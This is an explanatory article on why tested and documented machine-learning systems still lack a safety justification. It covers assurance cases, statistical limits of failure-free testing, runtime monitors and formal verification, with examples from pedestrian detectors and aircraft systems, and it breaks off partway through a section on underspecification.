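# Machine learning practice and safety assurance: why tested and documented systems still lack a justification

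## What assurance requires and what machine learning development produces

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a mathematical model to data instead of having a programmer write the rules. Developers now put learned models into cars, aircraft and hospitals, where a mistake can injure someone. Safety assurance is the much older engineering work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering. Their 2025 report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, found "minimal interaction" between the two fields. Its most important finding was that they differ in their methods, standards and cultures.

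Developers might train a car's pedestrian detector on labelled street photographs and find that it gets 95% right on a test set of photographs they held back. Machine learning researchers would consider that a good score. The National Academies committee counts a 5% error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark. The remaining question is whether a car with this detector should be allowed to drive.

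The score leaves most of that question open. The detector can miss a person who is there or report a person who isn't, and a single percentage combines the two. It also doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly across conditions or concentrated at night or on small children. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 wrong answers an hour. Most of those will be harmless, because the next picture corrects them. Whether an error causes harm depends on the car's speed, its brakes, the software between the camera and the brakes, and whether a driver is watching, none of which the test set covers.

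### From hazards to requirements

Safety engineers start with the harm. They define a hazard as a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a car heading toward a pedestrian it has not detected. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts for a given use, and the National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below that level. So nobody can call the detector safe or unsafe until someone has decided what risk is tolerable, which engineers cannot measure. The committee describes this as a decision for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to reach through discussion, and the answer depends on the use. The same aircraft, for example, has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in the air force.

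The next steps are more mechanical. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, choose safeguards, write safety requirements for the whole system, and divide those among its components. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, went through this exercise for a detector very like the one above. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for country roads that exists only in a simulator. Their hazard workshop came up with two hazards. In a "missed pedestrian", the car fails to brake for a person; the severity is very high, but the driver can still brake. In "ghost braking", the car brakes hard for nothing; this can also kill, and the driver has almost no means of counteracting it. (A developer who looked only at how many pedestrians the model finds would overlook this hazard entirely.)

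The system requirement covers both hazards in one sentence: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From there Borg and colleagues work down to numbers for the learned component, which apply whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. Among other things, the detector must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy;
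- miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres;
- keep false alarms to 0.1% per image;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss no pedestrian in more than one image.

A detector with a 95% score might meet the accuracy threshold if its test photographs show people at those distances. The requirement on sequences is harder to meet. Suppose the detector misses a given pedestrian in 5% of images, independently from one image to the next. The chance of at most one miss in five images is then 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 97.7%, which is below the required 99%. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next.

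Borg and colleagues started from the 93% threshold in a worked example of AMLAS, a six-stage assurance method from the University of York. Aviation engineers prefer to derive such thresholds from the tolerable risk. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot is looking out of the window anyway, so the tolerable rate is one in a thousand flight hours. After analysing what could cause the loss, engineers allow the learned component to miss a sign in 4 of every 10,000 flights. Assuming two signs in an average four-hour flight, they halve that to 2 in 10,000 signs. This target applies to the whole component, which confirms a sign only after checking twelve images. Converting the target into an error rate per image takes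 further work, and Pai notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to do it.

The National Academies committee compares the 5% error rate on ImageNet with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The gap is real, but the two figures are not yet comparable, because the first counts wrong answers per image and the second counts subsystem failures. The required rate also depends on the severity of the hazard and on what else could keep an error from causing harm.

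Once requirements exist, engineers check the system against them. Verification establishes that the system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it serves its safety purpose in the real world. Machine learning developers use "validation" differently, so a developer and a safety engineer can agree that a model has "passed validation" and mean different things. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of assurance methods, that validation in machine learning means the development team's frequent measurement of a model during training, which it uses to tune the training. In engineering, validation means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs.

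Either kind of check needs an operational domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather or patient groups, in which the makers intend the system to work. Checking must continue after release because roads change and systems encounter things that are missing from the images collected for them. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report on them, under a framework centred on a document called a safety case.

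### The assurance case

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will do what its makers intend in a particular use and setting. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. A claim is the statement to be justified, evidence is the facts on which the justification rests, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues observe in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019) that top claims are usually too vague to check directly against evidence. Engineers therefore split them into sub-claims until they reach statements that a test or an inspection could support or refute.

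A toy version for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

- Top claim: the car's automatic braking is acceptably safe.
- Context: country roads in daylight, an attentive driver, and a tolerable risk agreed with the regulator.
  - Sub-claim: the engineers have identified all credible hazards. Evidence: the workshop record and an outside review of it.
  - Sub-claim: if the detector meets its requirements, the risk from missed pedestrians and ghost braking stays tolerable. Evidence: braking-distance calculations and trials of the whole car.
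  - Sub-claim: the detector meets its requirements throughout the operational domain. Evidence: test results by distance, light and weather, and a report on how well the test photographs represent those roads.
  - Sub-claim: the car copes when the detector is wrong. Evidence: tests with deliberately corrupted detections.
  - Sub-claim: all of this stays true after release. Evidence: in-service monitoring, with a rule for when to withdraw the system.

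The 95% score belongs in this case as part of the evidence for the sub-claim about the detector's requirements. Even for that sub-claim, it is weak evidence without the report on the photographs.

Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical scheme from the University of York that uses arrows to link claims, reasoning steps and evidence, though SCSC adds that drawing an argument does not make it true. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which used them for plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and was legally required to produce them under 1965 legislation. Those early cases were narratives. Explicit arguments came later, partly because engineers had no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative. Rushby quotes three researchers who studied industrial safety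 cases in 1995. They often found a convincing argument, but they had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract it.

Aviation has done very well without an explicit argument, which raises doubt about whether one is necessary. Its guideline for airborne software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and gives no explicit rationale for them. Yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements. To engineers of a new technology who want to copy aviation, this record can seem like a reason to write a checklist and do nothing more.

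Aviation's confidence in DO-178C rests on decades of flying with one kind of software, and Rushby points out that the relevance of such a record becomes unclear once the methods or the systems change. A learned pedestrian detector differs greatly in both, so aviation's record is a poor basis for trusting it.

### What each stage of development leaves behind

Ashmore and colleagues divide machine learning development into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Each stage produces some kind of record, and a safety engineer who joins the project late will have to work from those records.

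In data management, developers collect examples, clean and label them, sometimes add artificial ones, and set some aside for verification. This stage produces datasets, which Ashmore and colleagues want to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. These properties can be hard to achieve. Photographs of German road signs are little use for a car in Britain, and labellers can disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. As well as scenery, the data should cover problems that are part of the operational domain, such as a fly on the lens, and failures of the system itself, such as a cracked lens, since a detector may encounter either.

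In model learning, developers choose a type of model, define a measure of its error on the training data, and adjust its parameters to reduce that error. The record consists of the trained model and any training settings and measurements they kept. Ashmore and colleagues report that teams often overlook the version control needed to reproduce a result, and that companies often treat the training settings as confidential.

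In model verification, developers run the finished model on data it was not trained on, and they usually record a test score or a table of scores. Ashmore and colleagues describe a broader process in which engineers turn the requirements into tests, cover all the operating conditions, and document the assumptions and limits of the result. They note that developers often treat this stage lightly when the application isn't critical. They also say that researchers over-report simple metrics because they are easy to produce, and don't explain how those metrics are relevant to the operating domain.

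In model deployment, engineers connect the model to sensors and other software, monitor it and update it. This stage produces a running system and whatever logs it keeps. Ashmore and colleagues would store at least the model's inputs for accident investigations, but they list what else to store, how often and for how long as an open problem. They also expect the model to be wrong occasionally, so the surrounding system has to detect wrong outputs and replace them with something safe.

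Developers who publish a model may add a model card, a short document describing the model's intended use, test results and limits. The table compares these records with the questions that an assurance case for the car must answer, assuming the developers prepared each record well.

| Question for the assurance case | Dataset | Test score | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm can the car do, and how? | No | No | In part: known limits of the model |
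| How much risk is tolerable? | No | No | No |
| In what conditions must the system work? | Only by implication, from what the examples show | No | In part: intended use of the model |
| What must the detector achieve for the car to be safe? | No | No: a result without a threshold | No |
| How often does the detector err? | Supplies the material for a test | Yes, on average, for data like the test set | Repeats the score, perhaps by subgroup |
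| What happens in the car when it errs? | No | No | No |
| Will the answers hold after release? | No | No | No |
| Why is the evidence sufficient? | No | No | No |

Most of the empty rows are arguably the car maker's responsibility, since the model's developers may not know which vehicle their detector will end up in and so cannot list its hazards. But the car maker needs to know how errors vary with distance, light and weather, and whether they come in runs, and it cannot recover any of that from an average. In ordinary safety engineering, the developers would have known what to measure from a chain of requirements. Ashmore and colleagues note that the machine learning workflow has no formal, traceable breakdown of requirements of this kind.

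### A specification made of examples

More careful documentation would fill some of those rows, but it would not remove a deeper difference. According to the National Academies committee, each component in conventional design has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples.

An engineer can specify braking software with a sentence such as "apply full braking when the detector reports a pedestrian and the time to collision is below the threshold", and a colleague can check the program against it. Nobody can write a comparable sentence defining which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, which is largely why developers use machine learning for detection. Bloomfield and colleagues call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone, verify". The detector can still have written requirements, as in SMIRK,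 but these specify how often it must be right, and only the labelled examples determine the correct answer for any given picture.

A specification of this sort always has gaps, since no one can photograph every street scene. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly between its examples, which it sometimes doesn't. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats a case from the automotive standard ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder, who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. No engineer had written a rule that pedestrians move at walking speed. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A reviewer might well have rejected a written rule about snow, but the system had no written rule to review.

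Some familiar software checks are also less informative for machine learning. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Ashmore and colleagues explain that a test can exercise nearly all of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves, because the behaviour is encoded in the learned parameters.

Aviation engineers have traditionally declined to assign failure probabilities to software, relying instead on a rigorous development process. Pai expects them to need such probabilities for learned components, and defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Once training ends, a model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the only randomness is in which pictures it receives. If a car's model misclassifies skateboarders, moving the car to a town with more of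 them raises its probability of failure, even though its parameters stay the same.

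## What a test score can prove in theory

Developers can estimate a model's probability of failure by testing it on inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use and counting the wrong answers. The best possible result is no wrong answers, so it makes sense to start with how much that would prove.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n pedestrians without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high and the test is long, this chance is tiny, so a clean result counts against high values of p. Statisticians usually rule out every value that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

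p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. If a detector finds all 1,000 pedestrians in a test, its miss rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. To find the size of the smallest test that could demonstrate a required failure rate, developers can divide 3 by that rate.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars. On US roads in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table applies the formula to this and other requirements, including two from SMIRK and from Pai's aircraft.

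| Requirement | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | 42 pedestrians |
| A taxiing aircraft's sign detector misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 signs |
| A driverless car injures people no more often than US traffic did in 2013 (77 reported injuries per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| A driverless car kills people no more often than US traffic did in 2013 | 275 million miles |
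| A system has at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Testing works well for the requirements at the top of this table. If the 42 pedestrians are a random sample, a developer can determine in a day whether the SMIRK requirement is met. Testing works poorly for the requirements at the bottom, which concern harm to people.

The last row is the usual target for aircraft systems whose failure would prevent a safe landing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to a rule that such a failure should not be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. The demand is reasonable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have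 about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Researchers quote different figures for the testing time because they ask slightly different questions, but all the figures are too long for anyone to run the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years, and a 95% chance requires 19 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated that a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its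 first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test.

They also all assume that the test either has no failures or stops at the first one. Kalra and Paddock expect driverless cars to kill people occasionally. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Driverless fleets now cover distances that seemed impractical in 2016 (Waymo had counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025), but they drive those miles after release, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before it.

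Littlewood and Strigini found that fixing each fault as testing reveals it brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

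Butler and Finelli show that the expected test time can fall to a practical length if the system rarely receives an input and testers can run each input quickly. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A car's camera takes ten or more pictures a second, so testing at a tenth of a second per picture would save no time.

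### What an average hides

Even a well-established failure rate is an average, and an average can hide a hazard. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 40% on wet nights. If wet nights make up 1% of the test, it misses 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or 1.4% overall. If a taxi company then uses the same detector in a rainy city where wet nights make up 20% of encounters with pedestrians, it misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8%.

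The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Cutting the wet-night miss rate from 40% to 1% would lower the overall test error from 1.4% to 1.0%. Developers could get the same improvement by cutting the daytime miss rate from 1% to 0.6%, which may well be easier, without improving wet-night detection at all. Even a larger test set of 10,000 pedestrians would include only 100 from wet nights. If an improved detector found all 100, the 3/n bound would still only put its wet-night miss rate below 3%.

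Safety engineers need a sum over scenarios instead:

risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(miss in that scenario) × P(harm, given the miss in that scenario)

The first factor depends on where and when people use the car, the second on the detector, and the third on the rest of the car, the driver and the road. If some harms are worse than others, engineers also weight each term by severity. Suppose a daytime miss leads to harm one time in 1,000, because the driver nearly always sees the person, and a wet-night miss leads to harm one time in 20. If wet nights make up 1% of encounters, the risk is about 2 harms per 10,000 encounters, and wet nights account for 95% of it. If they make up 20%, the risk rises nineteenfold, to about 40 per 10,000, while the miss rate rises sixfold.

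The National Academies committee would like benchmark datasets to divide the task into scenarios and rate the severity of the harms in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk tolerable across a range of scenario probabilities, since nobody knows the exact probabilities. The committee found few public datasets of any kind for safety-critical uses.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states a similar condition in terms of individual inputs. The system is acceptably safe if it keeps its safety guarantees on a large enough share of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the operational domain, with each input weighted by how likely it is in use. Testers can't calculate this share, because nobody has a probability for every possible street scene. They count failures in a sample instead, and the sample's failure rate matches the weighted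 rate only if the sample has the same mix of inputs as the road.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The sampling mix is one of four assumptions behind the 3/n bound. The trials must also be independent, the model must stay the same, and the labels must be correct. Machine learning projects rarely satisfy all four.

Independence is usually the first assumption to fail. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, cut from videos of 50 pedestrians, and the detector finds the person in every one. Counting each image as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. But if success depends mostly on what the person is wearing and where they are standing, the test is closer to 50 trials, and the bound is 6%.

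The right mix of test inputs is hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to sample accurately from the "operational profile", which is the set of inputs the system will receive in use and how often each will occur. They warn that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Littlewood and Strigini add that the reliability of the same program can vary considerably between users. In 1993 nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Experiments on learned models have since shown how much accuracy can change when the data change.

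Test results also describe only the version that developers tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. They had in mind a programmer who changes a few lines. Retraining can adjust every parameter in a network, so it is hard to see why any earlier failure-free trials should count toward the new version without further argument.

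Labelling errors also limit what a test can prove. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail 0.5% of the time, and no test with those labels can confirm a lower failure rate. Errors that make a detector look worse than it is are at least on the safe side, but errors that hide its failures are more dangerous. A labeller who overlooks a person in a dark coat will mark the detector correct for overlooking the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers need so much training data that they often have another AI system label it. If they label test data the same way, the two systems may well share blind spots.

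### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies committee considers the gap between a 5% error on ImageNet and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". To compare the two, engineers have to convert the hourly rate into a rate per image, using a formula from Butler and Finelli. If a system handles K inputs an hour for t hours and may fail with probability P in that time, the permitted failure rate per input is −ln(1 − P)/(Kt), or about P/(Kt) when P is small. At ten images a second, one failure in a billion hours is one failure in 36 trillion images. If every wrong answer were a dangerous failure, a detector with a 5% error rate would need to reduce that rate by a factor of nearly two trillion.

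Most wrong answers do no harm, though. Here is a made-up example of how the radar and the driver might narrow the gap:

- A pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours of driving.
- The detector has four seconds, or 40 pictures, to notice. If it missed the person in each picture with an independent probability of 5%, it would miss all 40 with a probability of about 10⁻⁵². No engineer should believe that number, because consecutive misses are not independent. Say that one pedestrian in 1,000 stays invisible throughout.
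- The radar misses one in 100 of those people.
- The driver fails to brake for one in ten of the people that the radar misses.

Multiplying these gives 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. That is within a factor of ten of the aviation target, even though the detector is wrong in one picture out of 20. The camera's factor in the product is the one in 1,000 rather than the 5%, and an average score per image is almost no evidence about it. The last two factors are also easy to get wrong, because they concern the radar and the driver in situations where the camera has already failed.

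This is why Burton distinguishes sporadic errors, which later processing can filter out, from consecutive ones, which are harder to filter. Burton's example requirement for a pedestrian detector therefore applies to any sequence of N images, as SMIRK's does. False alarms are often easier to catch than misses, for instance by checking whether an object moves at a possible speed.

A system can also fail when its sensors do detect the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its sensors then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and each time the classification changed, the tracking software failed to work out where she was going. The car would have passed a test of whether it could detect an object there.

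### Why testing needs understanding

Regulators certify aircraft systems to one failure in a billion hours without the 340,000 years of testing it would take to demonstrate that rate by tests alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft engineers examine the design until they have strong reasons to believe it contains few faults or none. They check that the requirements make the aircraft safe, that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that nothing else in the program does harm. Testing then adds support to a belief that comes mainly from understanding the system. Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on tests for learned components because engineers cannot, at least for now, understand a neural network in this way. Its developers arrived at its millions of parameters by experiment, and nobody can tell from the parameters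 why it should behave well on a picture it has never processed.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that safety should depend as little as possible on the learned component. They call this the dependability perspective, as opposed to a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the component good enough through careful training and evaluation. It means surrounding the component with guards, which are simpler parts that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when necessary. In an easy case, where an AI-controlled drone has to stay inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can assure both systems by conventional methods, so they hardly need to trust the AI.

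Cars are much harder, because a guard that prevents collisions has to know where the pedestrians are, and the best way to find out is another learned detector. A conventional emergency brake doesn't need one, but it addresses only forward collisions, which are one hazard among many. Hard braking is also sometimes the wrong response, and false alarms create a hazard of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby are torn between guards that they could assure but that might be too crude, and guards that might work well but that they can't assure. They suggest, among other things, changing the task, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

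How far the argument applies to cars depends on the tolerable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who called a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough". A society that accepted parity with human drivers would tolerate about 3 deaths in 10 million hours (at an average speed of 30 miles per hour), which is about 300 times laxer than the aviation target. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that for moderately critical systems, statistical testing with a modest amount of analysis can make a plausible case. Their claim that testing alone is insufficient is almost undeniable at the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the target is 10⁻³ per use, 3,000 good random samples might be enough, provided testers can satisfy the assumptions behind the statistics.

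### The uncertainty that a confidence level leaves out

Burton accepts that the argument for a learned component must be statistical, and sets out what must accompany the statistics. In his causal model, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the trained model. An input during use, which engineers call a triggering condition, exposes the weakness and produces a wrong output, which becomes a failure if nothing downstream catches it.

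Each link needs its own evidence. Engineers can measure the failure rate directly, test for particular weaknesses such as runs of errors or sensitivity to sensor noise, and measure what proportion of the errors the safeguards catch in operation. They can also change the design, for instance by setting criteria for the training data, and check whether the other measurements improve. Burton doesn't expect any one of these to be enough. Even together they leave an inductive step from the evidence to the claim, a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as they can.

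Burton's later work on the subject, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), gives the name "assurance gap" to a lack of knowledge about how far the estimated failure rate differs from the actual rate in use. It sorts the possible reasons into four levels:

1. The world is partly random.
2. The evidence supports a probability only to some degree, which statisticians express with a confidence interval.
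3. The evidence may be incomplete or beside the point.
4. Nobody may understand the structure of the problem well enough to know what evidence to collect.

The 3/n bound covers only the first two levels. A pedestrian detector has a serious problem at the fourth level, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. More images like the ones developers already have would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce that problem. The 2023 paper proposes making the task easier instead, either by having the car detect every obstacle, human or not, or by restricting where it drives. A car that brakes for every obstacle will presumably do more ghost braking, though, and a car with a smaller operational domain is less useful.

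### Starting from prior evidence

One reply to the huge testing times is that they are calculated as if engineers knew nothing about the system beforehand, which is never true. Bayesian methods let engineers start from a prior belief and update it with test results. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a version called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose engineers have examined a design and are 95% sure it contains no faults. For the other 5%, they assume the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, the chance of a failure is at most about 1.3% in the next n hours and 3.6% in the next 10n hours. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would put those chances at 50% and 91%.

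That is a dramatic improvement, but little of it comes from the testing. Before any test, the engineers could already say that the chance of the system ever failing was no more than 5%, so the result depends heavily on where the 95% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered one source, the track record of a development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, and it takes 18 to reach 95%. "Success" means that the product went on to show ultra-high reliability in service, which few methods could demonstrate even once. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining such a record with testing would help, though not dramatically.

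Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic about conventional critical software, and aviation's record since then gives some support to their view. A learned detector poses a more basic problem, because nobody can be 95% sure that it contains no faults when its tests show a 5% error rate. Engineers could still apply the method to a conventional guard, or to a whole braking system if they had good reason to think its safeguards covered the detector's errors, but they would need a separate argument to show that the safeguards did so.

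Bloomfield and Rushby also reduce the testing needed by spreading the claim over time, which they call bootstrapping. A new system at first needs assurance only for its early use, not for a billion hours. If the first year's small fleet will run for 100,000 hours, then with the tenfold multiplier above, 10,000 hours of clean testing is enough. Each clean year then supports the claim for the next. They note that Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated mileage, and they agree that early users bear a greater risk. Bootstrapping also assumes that next year will resemble this one. A manufacturer that retrains its model halfway through the year has to explain why the earlier hours still count.

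### Monitors and second detectors

Another reply is to accept that the detector will sometimes fail and add a second system to catch its failures. This is attractive because two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses will fail together once in 100 million, provided that their failures are independent.

Failures of redundant systems usually aren't independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians by day and 40% on wet nights, and their misses are independent within each scenario. If wet nights make up 1% of encounters, each detector misses 1.4% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 0.02% chance that both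 miss the same person, but the true figure is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.4², or 0.17%, nearly nine times higher. Testers could in principle measure the joint failure rate directly, but at the levels that matter this would take thousands of years.

A monitor can instead watch for inputs that are unlike the training data and hand control to something safer, but it is hard to establish how well the monitor works. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains that engineers would need a precise definition of "unlike the training data", which they lack for street scenes, and enough examples of events that are rare by definition. They can create some examples artificially, but then have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

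Monitors have a second, less ambitious and perhaps more dependable use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which check the minor claims in an assurance case. One such claim might be that a car stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. If the car gets closer than that more often than expected, a sensor may be dirty or the safety case may be wrong, and the engineers can find out before anybody gets hurt.

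### Proving properties of networks

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some set, rather than testing a sample. For image classifiers, the set typically consists of all the pictures that differ from a given picture by no more than a small amount per pixel, which are too many to test individually, and the property is that the network gives them all the same label.

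The limits are partly due to scale. Many proof methods split the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular unit in the network is active. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million. The National Academies committee judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It relied on the 2023 round of an annual competition, whose benchmarks used small datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs 32 pixels wide). Verification methods may have improved since then. The committee considered meaningful guarantees for large language models infeasible with existing methods.

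Proofs have a second limitation that faster methods would not remove. A proof about small changes to one picture shows that the network's answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby object that a car needs accurate perception, and that robustness is only part of this. The proof also covers only small changes to the pictures that engineers chose, so they still have to decide how to sample the street. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that, in general, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may not match the world.

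Rain on a camera lens, for instance, doesn't correspond to a small change in each pixel. The committee mentions promising work in which researchers train a generative model to produce such changes and then verify the network against everything the model can produce. The proof would apply to the generative model's rain, so engineers would need other evidence that real rain looks like it.

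## Experiments on how far test results carry over to use

The 3/n bound assumes that test inputs have the same mix as the inputs in use. Researchers have tested how much this assumption matters, either by running the same models on different data or by comparing different models with the same test score.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested existing models on a new test set. They wanted the new images to be as similar to the old ones as possible, so they followed the procedure ImageNet's creators had used. They took photographs uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. Then they ran dozens of models on 10,000 of the new images.

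Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 72%, and Recht and colleagues equate this drop with about five years of progress in the field.

Bad luck in the sampling can't explain this, because with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. A more worrying possibility is that developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new images. In fact each point of improvement on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. (A constant loss that affected every model equally would escape this check.)

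The remaining possible cause of the drop is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs, varying only the share of workers who had picked each image. When an average of 73% of workers had picked an image, accuracy was 12 points below the original. At 85% it was 3 points below, and at 93% it was 2 points above. All three sets had correct labels. They had matched the main version to the original on this measure, but as few as ten workers judged each image, so the match was probably rough, which may account for some of the drop.

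In an assurance case, this weakens the step from "the detector scored 95%" to "the detector meets its requirement throughout the operational domain". A developer choosing the better of two models can mostly trust the ranking, which stayed the same, but a safety engineer has to show that a model meets a threshold, and the scores themselves did not carry over. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, and by their formula a model with 95% on the old version would get about 88% on the new one. If the requirement were 93%, the model would pass on the old test set and fail on the new one.

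### Equal scores from different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that had nearly identical test scores and looked for differences outside those tests. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. If the observed rate is 0.2, then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit perfectly. Testing the two versions on held-out early days wouldn't distinguish them, since both fit those days too. But the ten-day version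 predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, compared with less than 5% for the two-day version.

A neural network has millions of unknowns instead of two, and the same thing happens in steps:

1. Many settings of the parameters give a low error on the training data.
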